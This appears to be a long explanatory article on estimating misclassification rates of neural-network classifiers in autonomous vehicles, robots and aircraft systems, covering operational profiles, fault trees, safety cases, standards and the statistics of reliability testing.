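# Measuring the reliability of machine-learning classifiers in safety-critical autonomous systems

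## What does it mean for a classifier in an autonomous system to be reliable?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. A self-driving car may classify camera images by kind of road sign, and an underwater robot may classify sonar images by kind of object. Most such classifiers are now neural networks, which learn from labelled examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Engineers call a vehicle or robot with at least one trained component a learning-enabled system. Nobody can list in advance every input that its classifiers will get wrong, so the practical question is how often they will be wrong.

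*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) applies the terms of reliability engineering, a field much older than machine learning, to AI. In its account, a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions and documented evidence, whereas average accuracy on a benchmark (a standard set of test inputs) measures only capability. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), the report of an international workshop, describes the assurance of autonomous systems as an unresolved problem. It attributes part of the difficulty to physical surroundings that engineers cannot predict and to components whose inner workings they cannot inspect.

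### From image to action

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) describes a speed-limit sign reader that runs on a small computer in the car. A camera delivers 30 images a second. On every third image, a detector marks the regions that look like signs, without naming them. A tracker links those regions from image to image, so the software treats many views of one sign as one object. The classifier computes a probability for each of 41 kinds of sign in each marked region, and the most probable kind becomes the label. Blur and headlight glare can make the label flicker, so a last stage compares the five most recent labels for the same sign. Once one label has appeared often enough and with enough confidence, the software locks it and changes it only on stronger evidence.

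Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), an intelligent speed assistance system works out a "perceived speed limit" from road signs, map data or both, and displays it. If the driver exceeds that limit, the system gives a warning or reduces engine power. The driver can override the system.

An error can enter at any of these stages. If the detector overlooks a sign, the classifier receives no input and makes no mistake, but the car still misses the limit. If the classifier mislabels one view out of ten, the last stage may correct the error. An error rate therefore means little unless it is clear what counts as one use of the system, or one demand. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, scored three cars in two ways, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*. An MG ZS displayed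 the correct limit over 91.3% of the distance driven, just above the 90% that European law requires, but it registered only 74.3% of speed-limit changes correctly. A BMW i5 scored 98.39% and 90.3% on the same measures. Both measures are legitimate, but their results can differ because a wrong limit on a short stretch of road affects little of the distance and still counts as one full error.

These figures describe complete systems, including their maps. For the classifier alone, it is natural to count each marked region of an image that needs a label as one demand.

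### The probability of misclassification

To count errors, an assessor needs the ground truth, which is the correct label of each input. For a road sign, the correct label is what the sign actually shows, even if the image is poor. Testers call the procedure that supplies the ground truth an oracle, and it is often a person. For example, Mishra and colleagues annotated 50,732 video frames by hand and went through each video three times to reduce labelling errors.

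The usual measure is the probability of misclassification per random input, or pmi. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, used it in a first method for combining robustness tests with the expected mix of inputs. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extended that method and define pmi as

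pmi = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx

where x runs over every possible input. I(x) is an indicator: it equals 1 if the classifier mislabels x and 0 if it does not. Op(x) is the operational profile, the probability density with which x turns up as the next input in actual use. The indicator picks out the inputs on which the classifier fails, the profile gives each of them its weight, and the integral adds the weights up. An input that never occurs in use contributes nothing, however badly the classifier handles it. If the possible inputs are discrete, a sum replaces the integral.

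The pmi is the long-run share of errors on inputs drawn independently from the profile. It follows an older measure for conventional software, the probability of failure on demand (pfd), which is the chance that a system fails the next time it is called upon. For pmi, the demand is an input and the failure is a wrong label. Independence lets an assessor treat n test inputs like n tosses of a biased coin, but consecutive video frames of the same sign are not independent.

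The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. People often confuse it with the operational profile, which also describes how often those conditions occur. For example, the European Commission's rules for reading speed-limit signs define a small domain. The sign must be undamaged, uncovered and in clear view for at least a second, by day or night, without blinding sunlight, fog, heavy rain or snow. These rules determine which images count, but not what fraction of them a given car will meet after dark, which is needed to calculate pmi. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, makes the same point about obstacle detection for trains and proposes adding probabilities to the structured descriptions of conditions that engineers already write.

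The operating limits of a trained component are hard to define. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that engineers often use machine learning where they cannot write a full specification. Limits stated for the vehicle, such as weather or road type, may not correspond to any boundary in the image data.

### A worked example

Suppose that a sign classifier mislabels 0.1% of its inputs by day and 2% at night. (The figures are invented.) With only two conditions the integral shrinks to a weighted sum:

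pmi = (share of day inputs × 0.001) + (share of night inputs × 0.02)

For a fleet that meets 10% of its signs at night,

pmi = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0009 + 0.0020 = 0.0029

or about one error in 345 inputs. For a fleet that meets 40% of its signs at night,

pmi = 0.6 × 0.001 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.0006 + 0.0080 = 0.0086

or about one in 116. The rate has nearly tripled although the classifier is the same down to the last parameter. Even in the first fleet, night images cause more than two thirds of the errors. The weights are shares of inputs and not of hours, so a driver who passes few signs per hour after dark has a smaller night share than the clock suggests.

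The same sum works for any number of conditions. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the design domain into situations such as rain at night, keeps a separate estimate for each, and weights the estimates by how often each situation occurs.

A system may perform better at night than by day. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a system that missed 0.67% of signs by day and only 0.17% at night. Signs reflect headlights, which makes them stand out against a dark background, and slower driving gives the software more views of each one. The true night figure may be higher, because human checkers also struggle to confirm distant signs in the dark. These figures count missed signs rather than wrong labels, but the same arithmetic applies. Increasing the share of night driving from 10% to 40% would lower this system's overall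 miss rate from 0.62% to 0.47%.

### Why benchmark accuracy is not pmi

Subtracting a benchmark accuracy from 100% gives an error rate, which equals pmi only if the benchmark has the same mix of inputs as the operation. Wiesbrock illustrates this with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures will measure 94%, and a tester with the proportions reversed will measure 86%. Germany has roughly four cats for every three dogs, so the classifier's accuracy on pictures taken there at random is 90.7%. Both testers measured correctly, and either could have got 90.7% by reweighting the results to the real proportions.

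Many benchmarks deliberately balance their categories, or score them as if they were balanced, for good reasons. Mishra and colleagues give every kind of sign equal weight in some of their scores because rare signs, such as those for school zones, matter for safety. But this choice changes the results a lot. On one set of sign images, the YOLO-LLTS system labelled 83.89% of all signs correctly, but averaged 58.13% when each kind of sign counted equally. In the worked example, a test set with equal numbers of day and night images would give an error rate of 0.0105, more than three times the first fleet's pmi.

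Selection also affects which images enter the test set. The images in that comparison come from a collection of Indian road signs at night, which *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning* (2025) introduced to cover conditions missing from daytime benchmarks. The collection consists of frames from video recordings, excluding those with severe glare or motion blur. When Mishra and colleagues scored every frame of the source videos, the accuracy of three leading systems fell by between 17 and 21 percentage points. Because the camera and the roads were the same, this is unusually clear evidence that curation alone can inflate a system's measured accuracy.

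An average can be correct for its test set and still mislead. Herd and colleagues tested a detector for people on 10,000 road images. It found 65% of the people both overall and in clear daylight, but 58% on rainy nights and only 5 out of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. Twenty-two people are too few for a firm estimate, but the operator of a fleet on a foggy coast could not rely on the 65% figure.

Over 400 km, the European road test for speed assistance requires each of three road types to make up at least a quarter of the distance and darkness at least 15%. This makes results comparable between cars, but they do not estimate how reliable the system would be for a night-shift driver.

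Accuracy also gives all errors the same weight. Reading a 30 km/h sign as 50 is more dangerous than the reverse. Similarly, Dong and colleagues note that mistaking a red traffic light for green threatens safety, while mistaking green for red mainly causes delay. The definition of pmi can account for this if the assessor sets the indicator I(x) to 1 only for dangerous errors, but someone must first decide which errors are dangerous.

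### Local robustness

Neural networks are known to change their answer after tiny changes to an image, sometimes too small for a person to notice. Researchers therefore measure local robustness, i.e. how far a classifier keeps the same label for inputs close to a given one. In the strict version the classifier is robust around an image if no input within a set distance gets a different label; an input that does is an adversarial example. Dong and colleagues use a graded version. For a small region η and a label y,

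R(η, y) = ∫ I(the classifier gives x the label y) · Op(x | η) dx

with the integral taken over η. This is the probability that an input drawn from the region, according to the profile within it, receives the label y.

That definition does not require y to be correct. Dong and colleagues give the extreme case of a classifier that answers "dog" to every input. It is perfectly robust, since no change to an image alters its answer, but given the German proportions of cats and dogs, its pmi would be 4/7, or about 0.57. Robustness bears on reliability only when y is the ground truth, in which case the literature calls it astuteness. Astuteness around one image does not measure how often such images occur, so methods that build on it also use the operational profile.

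### Looking for faults and estimating reliability

Software engineers test for two purposes. They use debug testing to find faults, so a good debug test is likely to fail. Assessment testing estimates how often the system will fail in use, so its inputs must be representative of those the system will receive, including the many routine, easy cases.

In the fleet with 10% night driving, a tester hunting for the invented classifier's faults might run 1,000 night images and would expect about 20 errors, which would help the developers. A tester drawing 1,000 images at random from the operation would expect about three. Reporting the first result as the failure rate in operation would give 2%, which is about seven times too high. Selecting images can also make the estimate too low, for example when testers pick cases that look hard but that the classifier handles well.

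When conventional software fails a test, a programmer can usually trace the failure to a faulty line of code. Wiesbrock argues that a trained network has no such line, and that one misread image does not show the network to be defective, since some errors will always remain. That may understate the value of debug testing, because the errors it finds can be used in the next round of training. Dong and colleagues describe development as a loop of debugging, retraining and assessing. But counting the faults found in debugging does not give an estimate of pmi, however many cleverly selected tests are run.

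### The component and the system

Pmi is a property of the classifier, while safety depends on the whole vehicle and its surroundings, so either can be good while the other is poor. In July 2026 the Belgian road-safety group Johanna.be drove a Tesla with the company's supervised self-driving software for about 400 km. Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026) reports that the screen showed the car had recognised the 30 km/h signs, yet often displayed a limit of 50. The car exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h stretches tested around Brussels. If the signs on the screen reflect the classifier's output, the fault occurred after classification. Even a perfect classifier would not prevent all speeding, because Tesla's *Article 39* states that the software will in certain cases match the speed of surrounding traffic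 even above the detected limit.

Dong and colleagues connect the two levels by starting with the hazards of the whole system and tracing each one back, through a diagram called a fault tree, to basic events such as a particular kind of misclassification. The analysis gives a tolerable probability for each event, which the measured pmi must not exceed. That probability depends on everything else in the tree, including maps, brakes and an attentive driver. Safeguards outside the classifier can be simple. All three cars in Thatcham's tests at times displayed limits that do not exist in British law, including 15 and 100 mph, and Thatcham warns that an implausible limit could make a car with adaptive cruise control brake or accelerate harshly. A check against the list of legal limits would stop such readings from reaching the cruise control without changing the classifier's pmi.

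## How low must the misclassification rate be for the system to be safe?

How low the misclassification rate must be depends on how the system uses the classifier's labels. One error in a thousand images may be harmless in a vehicle that checks each label against later images and other sensors, but intolerable in one that acts on every label immediately. Engineers therefore work out a tolerable rate from the accidents they want to prevent.

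### From a hazard to the classifier

Dong and colleagues work through most of this procedure for a simulated robot that inspects underwater structures such as oil pipelines and the power cables of wind farms. The robot follows a series of way-points, recognises objects with a camera and finishes by docking in a cage. The analysis begins by requiring that, during the mission, the robot recognise every asset it is meant to inspect, avoid collisions, keep a minimum distance from each recognised asset and dock safely. The owner of a wind farm cares most about the cables, while the inspection company also cares about its vehicle.

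The next step is a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method chemical engineers developed for their plants. A team of specialists takes each connection in the system and asks what would happen if what passes along it deviated from the design. A fixed list of guide words, such as "too late", "no value" and "wrong value", keeps the team from considering only the failures that come to mind first. In the underwater robot, one connection carries data from the object detector to the software that avoids obstacles and plans the path. Under "wrong value", the team listed misclassification as a cause, with erratic navigation, an unsafe distance to assets, collision and failed inspection as the consequences.

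The team also proposed using acoustic guidance as a second source of information, keeping a greater distance whenever the classifier is uncertain, and requiring a minimum reliability for the classifier on critical objects. The requirement for a low pmi therefore first appears as one of several safeguards. If a remedy creates new requirements, the team repeats the study with those included.

A HAZOP table lists causes and consequences but omits the steps between them, so Dong and colleagues add a chain of events. The robot's planner uses the detector's output to compute the next way-point, and a controller drives the thrusters to move the robot towards it. If the detector mislabels an asset, the robot can therefore follow a path that runs too close to that asset. The chain has three events between the misclassification and the loss of safe distance.

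A fault tree joins all the chains that end in the same hazard. The hazard, called the top event, is at the top, and the failures of individual components, called basic events, are at the bottom. Logic gates connect them. Any one of the events below an OR gate is enough to cause the event above it, while all the events below an AND gate must happen. The probabilities under an OR gate approximately add up if the events are rare, and those under an AND gate multiply if the events are independent.

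### Dividing up the tolerable risk

Dong and colleagues do not set a numerical target for the robot, so the figures here are invented. Suppose that the robot may lose its safe distance in at most one of 10,000 approaches to an asset. Faults in propulsion and navigation account for 0.00004 of that 0.0001. The other route to the hazard needs two failures: misclassification misleads the planner, and the acoustic guidance fails to correct it, which happens in 1% of such cases. Then

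0.0001 = 0.00004 + (chance that misclassification misleads the planner) × 0.01

and the classifier may mislead the planner in at most 0.006 of approaches, or six in a thousand.

That allowance is sixty times the target for the whole robot only because of the acoustic guidance. The 1% has to be the guidance's failure rate *in the cases where the camera is wrong*. If something disturbs both the camera and the guidance, such as a strong current that shakes the vehicle, the guidance might fail in 10% of those cases. The classifier's allowance would then drop to 0.0006, even though the classifier had not changed.

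In practice, engineers run the calculation in both directions. They try different values for the basic events, see which ones affect the top event most, and look for the cheapest combination that meets the target. If the classifier exceeds its share of the allowed risk, they can retrain it or strengthen another part of the system. Dong and colleagues do this only for classification. They leave the detector's other tasks (locating objects, detecting them in time and tracking them) for later work, and each would need its own share of the risk.

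### How much risk is acceptable?

The acceptable failure rate for the whole system, at the top of the fault tree, cannot be derived from the tree itself. Regulators in different industries have set it using different rules, and Dong and colleagues collect several.

British law requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), so the operator must keep reducing it until the cost and effort of going further are no longer reasonable. This rule, which applies to the nuclear industry, does not set a numerical target by itself, and it requires more when a cheaper safeguard comes on the market. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as comparable existing ones, or "globally at least equivalent" (GALE). The US Food and Drug Administration similarly expects a new medical device to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Both rules give a usable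 target only where a comparable product exists and someone has recorded its failures. Under a fourth rule, minimum endogenous mortality, a new system must not add significantly to the natural death rate of the population group in which that rate is lowest.

Dong and colleagues favour setting safety targets for learning-enabled systems by comparing them with people. Researchers have studied targets for self-driving cars that range from as safe as human drivers to a hundred times safer, measured for example in deaths per mile. The underwater robot would naturally be compared with the divers and operators of remotely controlled vehicles who do the same inspections today. But little data on their performance exists, and Dong and colleagues urge the industry to start collecting it. Civil aviation could base its targets on historical accident rates because it had recorded accidents.

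Comparison with people has another weakness. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many of the human or automated systems used as baselines were never formally certified. If the baseline was unsafe, a new system judged "no worse than before" may be unsafe too.

### From errors per image to hazards per hour

Targets for whole systems are usually set per hour, mile or mission, while pmi is measured per input. A camera that delivers 10 images a second delivers 36,000 an hour, so a classifier with a pmi of 0.001 makes 36 errors an hour on average. If every error caused an accident, the vehicle would be unusable.

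Most single errors do no harm, because the next image arrives a tenth of a second later. Suppose that harm requires five wrong labels in a row, and that the classifier mislabels each image with probability 0.001. If the errors are independent, the chance that it mislabels all five images in a given run is 0.001⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵. If they are fully dependent, so that the classifier gets either all five right or all five wrong, the chance is 0.001.

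Real classifiers lie somewhere in between. A simple way to describe the middle ground is to let q stand for the chance that an error follows directly on an error. The chance that a run of five is wrong throughout is then 0.001 × q⁴. An hour contains 7,200 separate runs of five images, which gives these results:

| Chance q that an error follows an error | Chance that all five images are wrong | Wrong runs per hour |
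|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (independent) | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0000000000072 |
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.00072 |
| 0.5 | 0.0000625 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.00066 | 4.7 |
| 1 (fully dependent) | 0.001 | 7.2 |

The pmi is 0.001 in every row, but the first row gives one wrong run in about 16 million years and the last gives one every eight minutes. Even a q of 0.5, which would look like a flickering label on a screen, gives a wrong run about every two hours. An assessor who knows only the pmi therefore cannot say how often the vehicle will be in danger.

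Two further factors reduce the figures. A run of misclassifications matters only while something the vehicle must react to is in view, and other safeguards may still catch the error. Both factors belong in the fault tree, and the same warning about dependence applies to them.

### Why errors come in runs

A car at 50 km/h moves about 1.4 metres between images taken a tenth of a second apart, so the sign ahead, its background and the light are nearly the same in both. A trained network that no longer learns is deterministic, so the same image always gets the same label. The randomness comes from which scenes the vehicle encounters, and once it encounters a scene that the classifier misclassifies, it may stay in that scene for several seconds.

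How long a misclassification lasts depends on its cause. Random camera noise changes from image to image, so the errors it causes tend to come and go. A sticker on a road sign, low sun or a sign design missing from the training data can affect every image until the car has passed the sign. Waiting for more images helps against noise but much less against these persistent causes.

### An aircraft warning system

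*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives an error rate per image from a safety target for the whole system. Its example is a system that warns pilots when their taxiing aircraft approaches a "no entry" sign. A neural network reports whether each image from a forward-facing camera contains such a sign. The pilots should see the sign themselves, so the system is an extra layer of protection.

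Aviation engineers assign each failure a maximum average probability based on its severity. In this case, a false or missing warning counts as minor, meaning that it slightly reduces the safety margin or slightly increases the crew's work. The limit for minor failures is one in 1,000 flight hours. Aviation standards apply these probabilities only to hardware, and require stricter development work for conventional software the more critical it is. Pai departs from this practice by including the network's errors in the fault tree as a basic event with a probability, arguing that the network has a long-run failure rate for a given mix of inputs.

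An earlier study of the same system allowed a probability of 0.0004 per flight for missed signs, and halved it because an aircraft meets two such signs on an average flight. Pai keeps the resulting limit of 0.0002 per taxi operation. The system has twelve images in which to find the sign. That number is based on four assumptions: the aircraft taxis at 30 knots, the sign comes into range at 85 metres, the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft by 6 metres per second every second. The aircraft covers about 66 metres while the pilot reacts and brakes, which leaves a little over a second for detection.

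The software confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of the twelve images, in any order. The system therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If p is the chance of a miss in one image, and misses are independent, the binomial formula gives

P(no warning) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of twelve. The result equals the limit of 0.0002 when p is about 0.124. Pai rounds down for safety and requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 per image, at which the formula gives 0.00005. A network that overlooks the sign in one image out of ten would thus satisfy a system that may overlook only one sign in 5,000.

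The choice of formula also affects which miss rates are acceptable. In the earlier study, Dmitriev and colleagues (2024) used the Poisson distribution, an approximation suited to rare events, and accepted a miss rate of 0.19 with five detections out of twelve. The exact binomial formula gives a failure probability of 0.0004 for those values, which is twice the limit.

Pai acknowledges that the images are correlated, so the formula's assumption of independence is false, but responds that the formula serves only to set requirements. Engineers must then check the finished system on realistic image sequences against all the requirements, including the original 0.0002. Pai also argues that the requirements are already a tolerable worst case, because random errors lie between a network that is always right and one that is always wrong.

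That second argument does not hold. As an invented example, suppose that one sign in a hundred is hard to read, and that the network misses hard signs in 60% of images and other signs in 9.4%. The average miss rate is 9.9%, which meets the requirement. But the network misses a hard sign in seven or more of twelve images about two thirds of the time, so the system fails to warn of roughly 0.0067 of all signs, which is 33 times the limit. The per-image requirement is a reasonable goal for developers, but only the check on whole sequences can show that the system meets its target, and that check has to be based on the number of encounters with signs instead of the number of images.

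Pai gives no measured value for the correlation between images. The analysis also leaves out false alarms and confusion with other signs, which Pai says makes the requirements too optimistic.

### Redundant sensors

Designers often add a second sensor of a different type so that one can make up for the other's errors. Many driving systems combine cameras with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Multiplying the two error rates would again give a very small number, but the multiplication is valid only if the errors are independent. They may not be, because bad weather can degrade both sensors at once.

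Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, used error rates for different weather in a driving simulation, and chose them to approximate published findings:

| Weather | Camera-based detector | Lidar-based detector |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0 | 0 |
| Snow | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Rain | 0.55 | 0.50 |
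| Fog | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If a car spends 5% of its time in fog and the rest in clear weather, each detector has an overall error rate of 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03. The probability that both fail together is 0.05 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.018. This is twenty times the 0.0009 obtained by multiplying the two overall rates, even though the errors are independent within the fog. If both detectors also do worse in the same thick patches, the true figure is higher still.

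Pan and colleagues assume in their model that errors are independent within a given kind of weather. This is a much weaker assumption than overall independence, and easier to defend. However, their simulation cannot test it, because they insert the errors themselves, and it does not measure how often real cameras and lidars fail together.

### Errors that spread through a system

Pan and colleagues mainly study dependence between successive stages. In the simulated vehicle, two detectors pass their results to a module that works out where each object is on the road. They call the module's own mistakes primary errors and those triggered by a faulty detection propagated errors. The records do not show whether an error is primary or propagated, and a faulty detection makes a later error more likely but not certain.

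The model describes the rate of errors in the later module at time t. In the form that Pan and colleagues use for their numerical test, with the two detectors combined, it is

λ(t) = λ₀ + Σ α β e^(−β(t − tⱼ))

where λ₀ is the module's own constant error rate and the sum runs over all earlier detector errors, at times tⱼ. Each detector error raises the rate at once, and the effect then fades at a speed set by β as new data arrive. The parameter α is the average number of later errors that one detector error causes. In the test, each of two detectors made 0.2 errors per unit of time, α was 0.3 for both, and λ₀ was 0.5. The later module therefore made 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62 errors per unit of time in the long run, and about a fifth of them came from the detectors. An analyst who looked only at the later module's record would blame it for all 0.62.

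The standard fitting method recovered the true values well from artificial data of this kind, where they are known. Over 100 repetitions of the longest test, its estimates averaged 0.481 for λ₀ and 0.295 and 0.294 for the two values of α. The method has to treat every earlier error as a possible cause of every later one, so Pan and colleagues also developed a faster version that divides the record into shorter periods. This version was about as accurate unless the periods were too short, in which case the estimates of α fell to 0.25 because it missed effects that crossed from one period into the next.

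The driving simulation ran for 200 seconds at 20 readings a second and was repeated 30 times for each of seven scenarios. The weather stayed the same in four scenarios. In the other three, snow, rain or fog affected the detectors only from 50 to 100 seconds and from 150 to 200 seconds. Pan and colleagues fitted their model and several older ones to the first 180 seconds, then used them to predict the number of errors in the last 20 seconds. All the models did about equally well in constant weather, but the new model was clearly more accurate when the weather changed.

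The older models treat the error rate as constant or as changing smoothly over time, so a test with sudden bursts of errors was bound to be hard for them. Still, weather does change during real journeys, and the result is consistent with the fault-tree calculation. If an error in one component makes an error in the next more likely, engineers cannot set an allowable error rate for each as if the two were independent.

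### What the standards ask for

As of late 2026, no major standard for road vehicles or aircraft sets a maximum pmi that every classifier must meet. Instead, they increasingly call for a justified target for each system.

Aviation has moved furthest towards numerical targets for learned components. According to Pai, the 2024 guidance of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed linking the probability targets of the safety assessment to the component's measured performance, but did not explain how to derive one from the other. Binding rules are still being developed. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025 and closed the public consultation in March 2026. As of September, it had not yet responded to the comments. The proposal contains general standards for AI assurance, human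 factors and ethics, and a second proposal will adapt them to individual areas of aviation.

An industry standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, will cover the development work in more detail. The plan in August 2025 was to publish it by June 2026, but the European committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The first American ballot alone drew about 1,800 comments.

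According to the committee's presentation, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition of the standard covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. It also excludes the most critical functions. Aviation grades the required rigour of development from A, the strictest, to E, and the standard applies only up to level C. Developers must still carry out a hazard assessment, and if the result is level A or B, they cannot use the standard. It would therefore not cover an obstacle detector whose failure could by itself cause a crash.

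The presentation calls the approach "performance-based" and equates safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance", which implies a tolerated error rate. But it also describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, as in the older standards. The two statements are compatible if "correct" means that the model meets its performance requirements, including a maximum error rate. Someone must then derive that rate, as Pai does for the airport signs.

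For road vehicles, ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without any fault, such as when a working camera and bug-free software misread a scene. Under this standard, the manufacturer should define the acceptable level of risk and set validation targets, and a formula is included for the test distance. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this reasoning to AI components, whose requirements should follow from the vehicle's. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, centres on a documented safety argument. All three leave the manufacturer to choose and justify the classifier's error rate. The European rule for speed-limit assistance sets a threshold of 90%, but a manufacturer may meet it with a mediocre classifier and a good map.

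### The safety case

A manufacturer defends such a choice in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British nuclear regulation requires one. Lee and colleagues describe the common format, which consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the pmi is below 0.001". Evidence is a record that supports a claim, such as test results. An argument explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to establish the claim.

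Dong and colleagues provide a template that starts from the claim that the system is acceptably safe. Since that is too vague to test, they replace it with the claim that the system meets all its safety requirements. This step needs a supporting claim that the requirements are complete, and that they are valid under a rule such as ALARP. They then separate the requirements that involve probabilities from those that do not, and use the fault tree to divide the probabilistic ones among the components. The lowest-level claim is about the classifier's pmi and is accompanied by its evidence.

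A reviewer can challenge such an argument at any level. Even with perfect test results for the classifier, the argument fails if the hazard study overlooked a way for the robot to hit a cable, or if the fault tree multiplied the probabilities of dependent events as if they were independent. Dong and colleagues include a separate claim that the fault-tree analysis is sufficient, but only sketch the support for it.

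Lee and colleagues doubt that the traditional format suits AI in general, because developers discover many abilities of large models only after training and because suppliers may update a model without notice. The objection is weaker for a sign classifier with fixed categories and frozen parameters. It applies again as soon as the manufacturer retrains the classifier, because the evidence in the safety case then describes a program that is no longer in the car.

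## How many tests does it take to show a low failure rate?

Random operational testing is the most direct way to support a claim such as "the pmi is below 0.001". A tester draws inputs at random from the operational profile, runs the classifier on them and compares its labels with the ground truth. The method is model-agnostic because it needs only the classifier's outputs. Its drawback is that the number of tests required grows in inverse proportion to the failure rate the tester wants to rule out.

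### Tests without a failure

If the true pmi is p and the tester runs n independent tests, the number of failures follows the binomial distribution:

P(k failures) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

When k = 0, this reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that every test succeeds. A classifier with a pmi of 0.001 has a 90% chance of passing 100 tests without an error and a 37% chance of passing 1,000. Passing 1,000 tests without an error is therefore weak evidence that the pmi is below 0.001.

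The tester wants a clean run to be unlikely if the pmi is at or above the limit. Let α be the largest chance of a wrongful pass that the tester will accept. A higher pmi makes a clean run rarer, so it is enough to check the case where p equals the limit:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05, and the formula gives 2,995 tests for a limit of 0.001 and 29,956 for 0.0001. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the number of tests is about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n tests without a failure, it also gives a 95% confidence bound on the pmi of about 3/n. Raising the confidence to 99% increases the number of tests by about half, to about 4.6/p.

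The 95% means that a classifier with a failure rate at or above the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that this classifier has a 95% chance of being below the limit, because that chance also depends on what the assessor knew before the test.

The fault tree for the underwater robot allowed misclassification to mislead the planner in up to 0.006 of approaches, as long as the acoustic guidance rarely failed at the same time. Showing that the robot meets this limit takes 498 approaches without such an error. If the guidance is less dependable and the limit drops to 0.0006, it takes 4,992. In Pai's airport example, the number of tests depends heavily on whether failures are counted per image or per encounter with a sign. Showing a miss rate below 0.1 per image takes only 29 tests without a miss, but showing that the whole warning system meets its limit of 0.0002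 takes almost 15,000 separate encounters without a failure.

### When some tests fail

A single failure ends a test that allows none. The tester can instead decide in advance to tolerate one or two failures and run more tests. For small p, the required number follows from the Poisson distribution:

Σ e^(−λ) · λⁱ / i! ≤ α, summed from i = 0 to k

where k is the number of failures allowed and λ = n · p is the number expected at the limit. For a limit of 0.001 and 95% confidence, the results are:

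| Failures allowed | Tests needed | Chance of passing if the true pmi is 0.0005 | Chance of passing if the true pmi is 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 (3.0/p) | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 4,740 (4.7/p) | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | about 6,300 (6.3/p) | 39% | 97% |

Good classifiers are most likely to fail the shortest test. A classifier with a failure rate one-tenth of the limit still fails this test about a quarter of the time, and a manufacturer that wants a 95% chance of passing needs a failure rate nearly 60 times lower than the limit. The longer tests in the lower rows do not support a stronger claim, but a good classifier is less likely to fail them through bad luck.

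The tester has to choose the row before starting, because extending a test after a failure raises the chance of a wrongful pass above α (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*). For example, a tester might plan for no failures, see one, and carry on to 4,740 tests in the hope of seeing no more. A classifier exactly at the limit then passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, or 9.4% if the tester allows a second extension to 6,300.

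Repeated attempts have a similar effect. After a failed test, developers normally change the classifier and test it again on new inputs. If none of the changes helps and every version's failure rate stays exactly at the limit, each version has a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of 14 versions passes is 51%. A reviewer should therefore ask how many test campaigns came before the successful one.

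### What the formula assumes

The formula requires independent tests. Suppose a tester uses 30 images of each of 100 road signs, and the classifier gets either all the images of a sign right or all of them wrong. The tester then has only 100 independent results, so the bound on the failure rate is about 0.03, whereas 3,000 independent tests would give a bound of 0.001.

The tests must also come from the operational profile. A classifier that makes no errors by day but mislabels 2% of signs at night would pass any number of daytime tests, yet its pmi is 0.002 in a fleet that encounters 10% of its signs at night. The results would not show that the tests came from the wrong profile, because the formula uses only the number of tests and the number of failures.

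Finally, the classifier must stay the same during and after the test. Strictly, any retraining resets the count to zero, unless someone can show that the old results still apply to the new version.

### Wrong labels

Testers also need correct labels, which becomes harder as the target failure rate gets lower. If the oracle mislabels a share e of the images, correct answers on those images count as failures, so the apparent failure rate is roughly p + e. With e at 0.001, even a perfect classifier would appear to fail about 30 times in the 29,956 tests needed for a limit of 0.0001, and it would have practically no chance of finishing them without a recorded failure.

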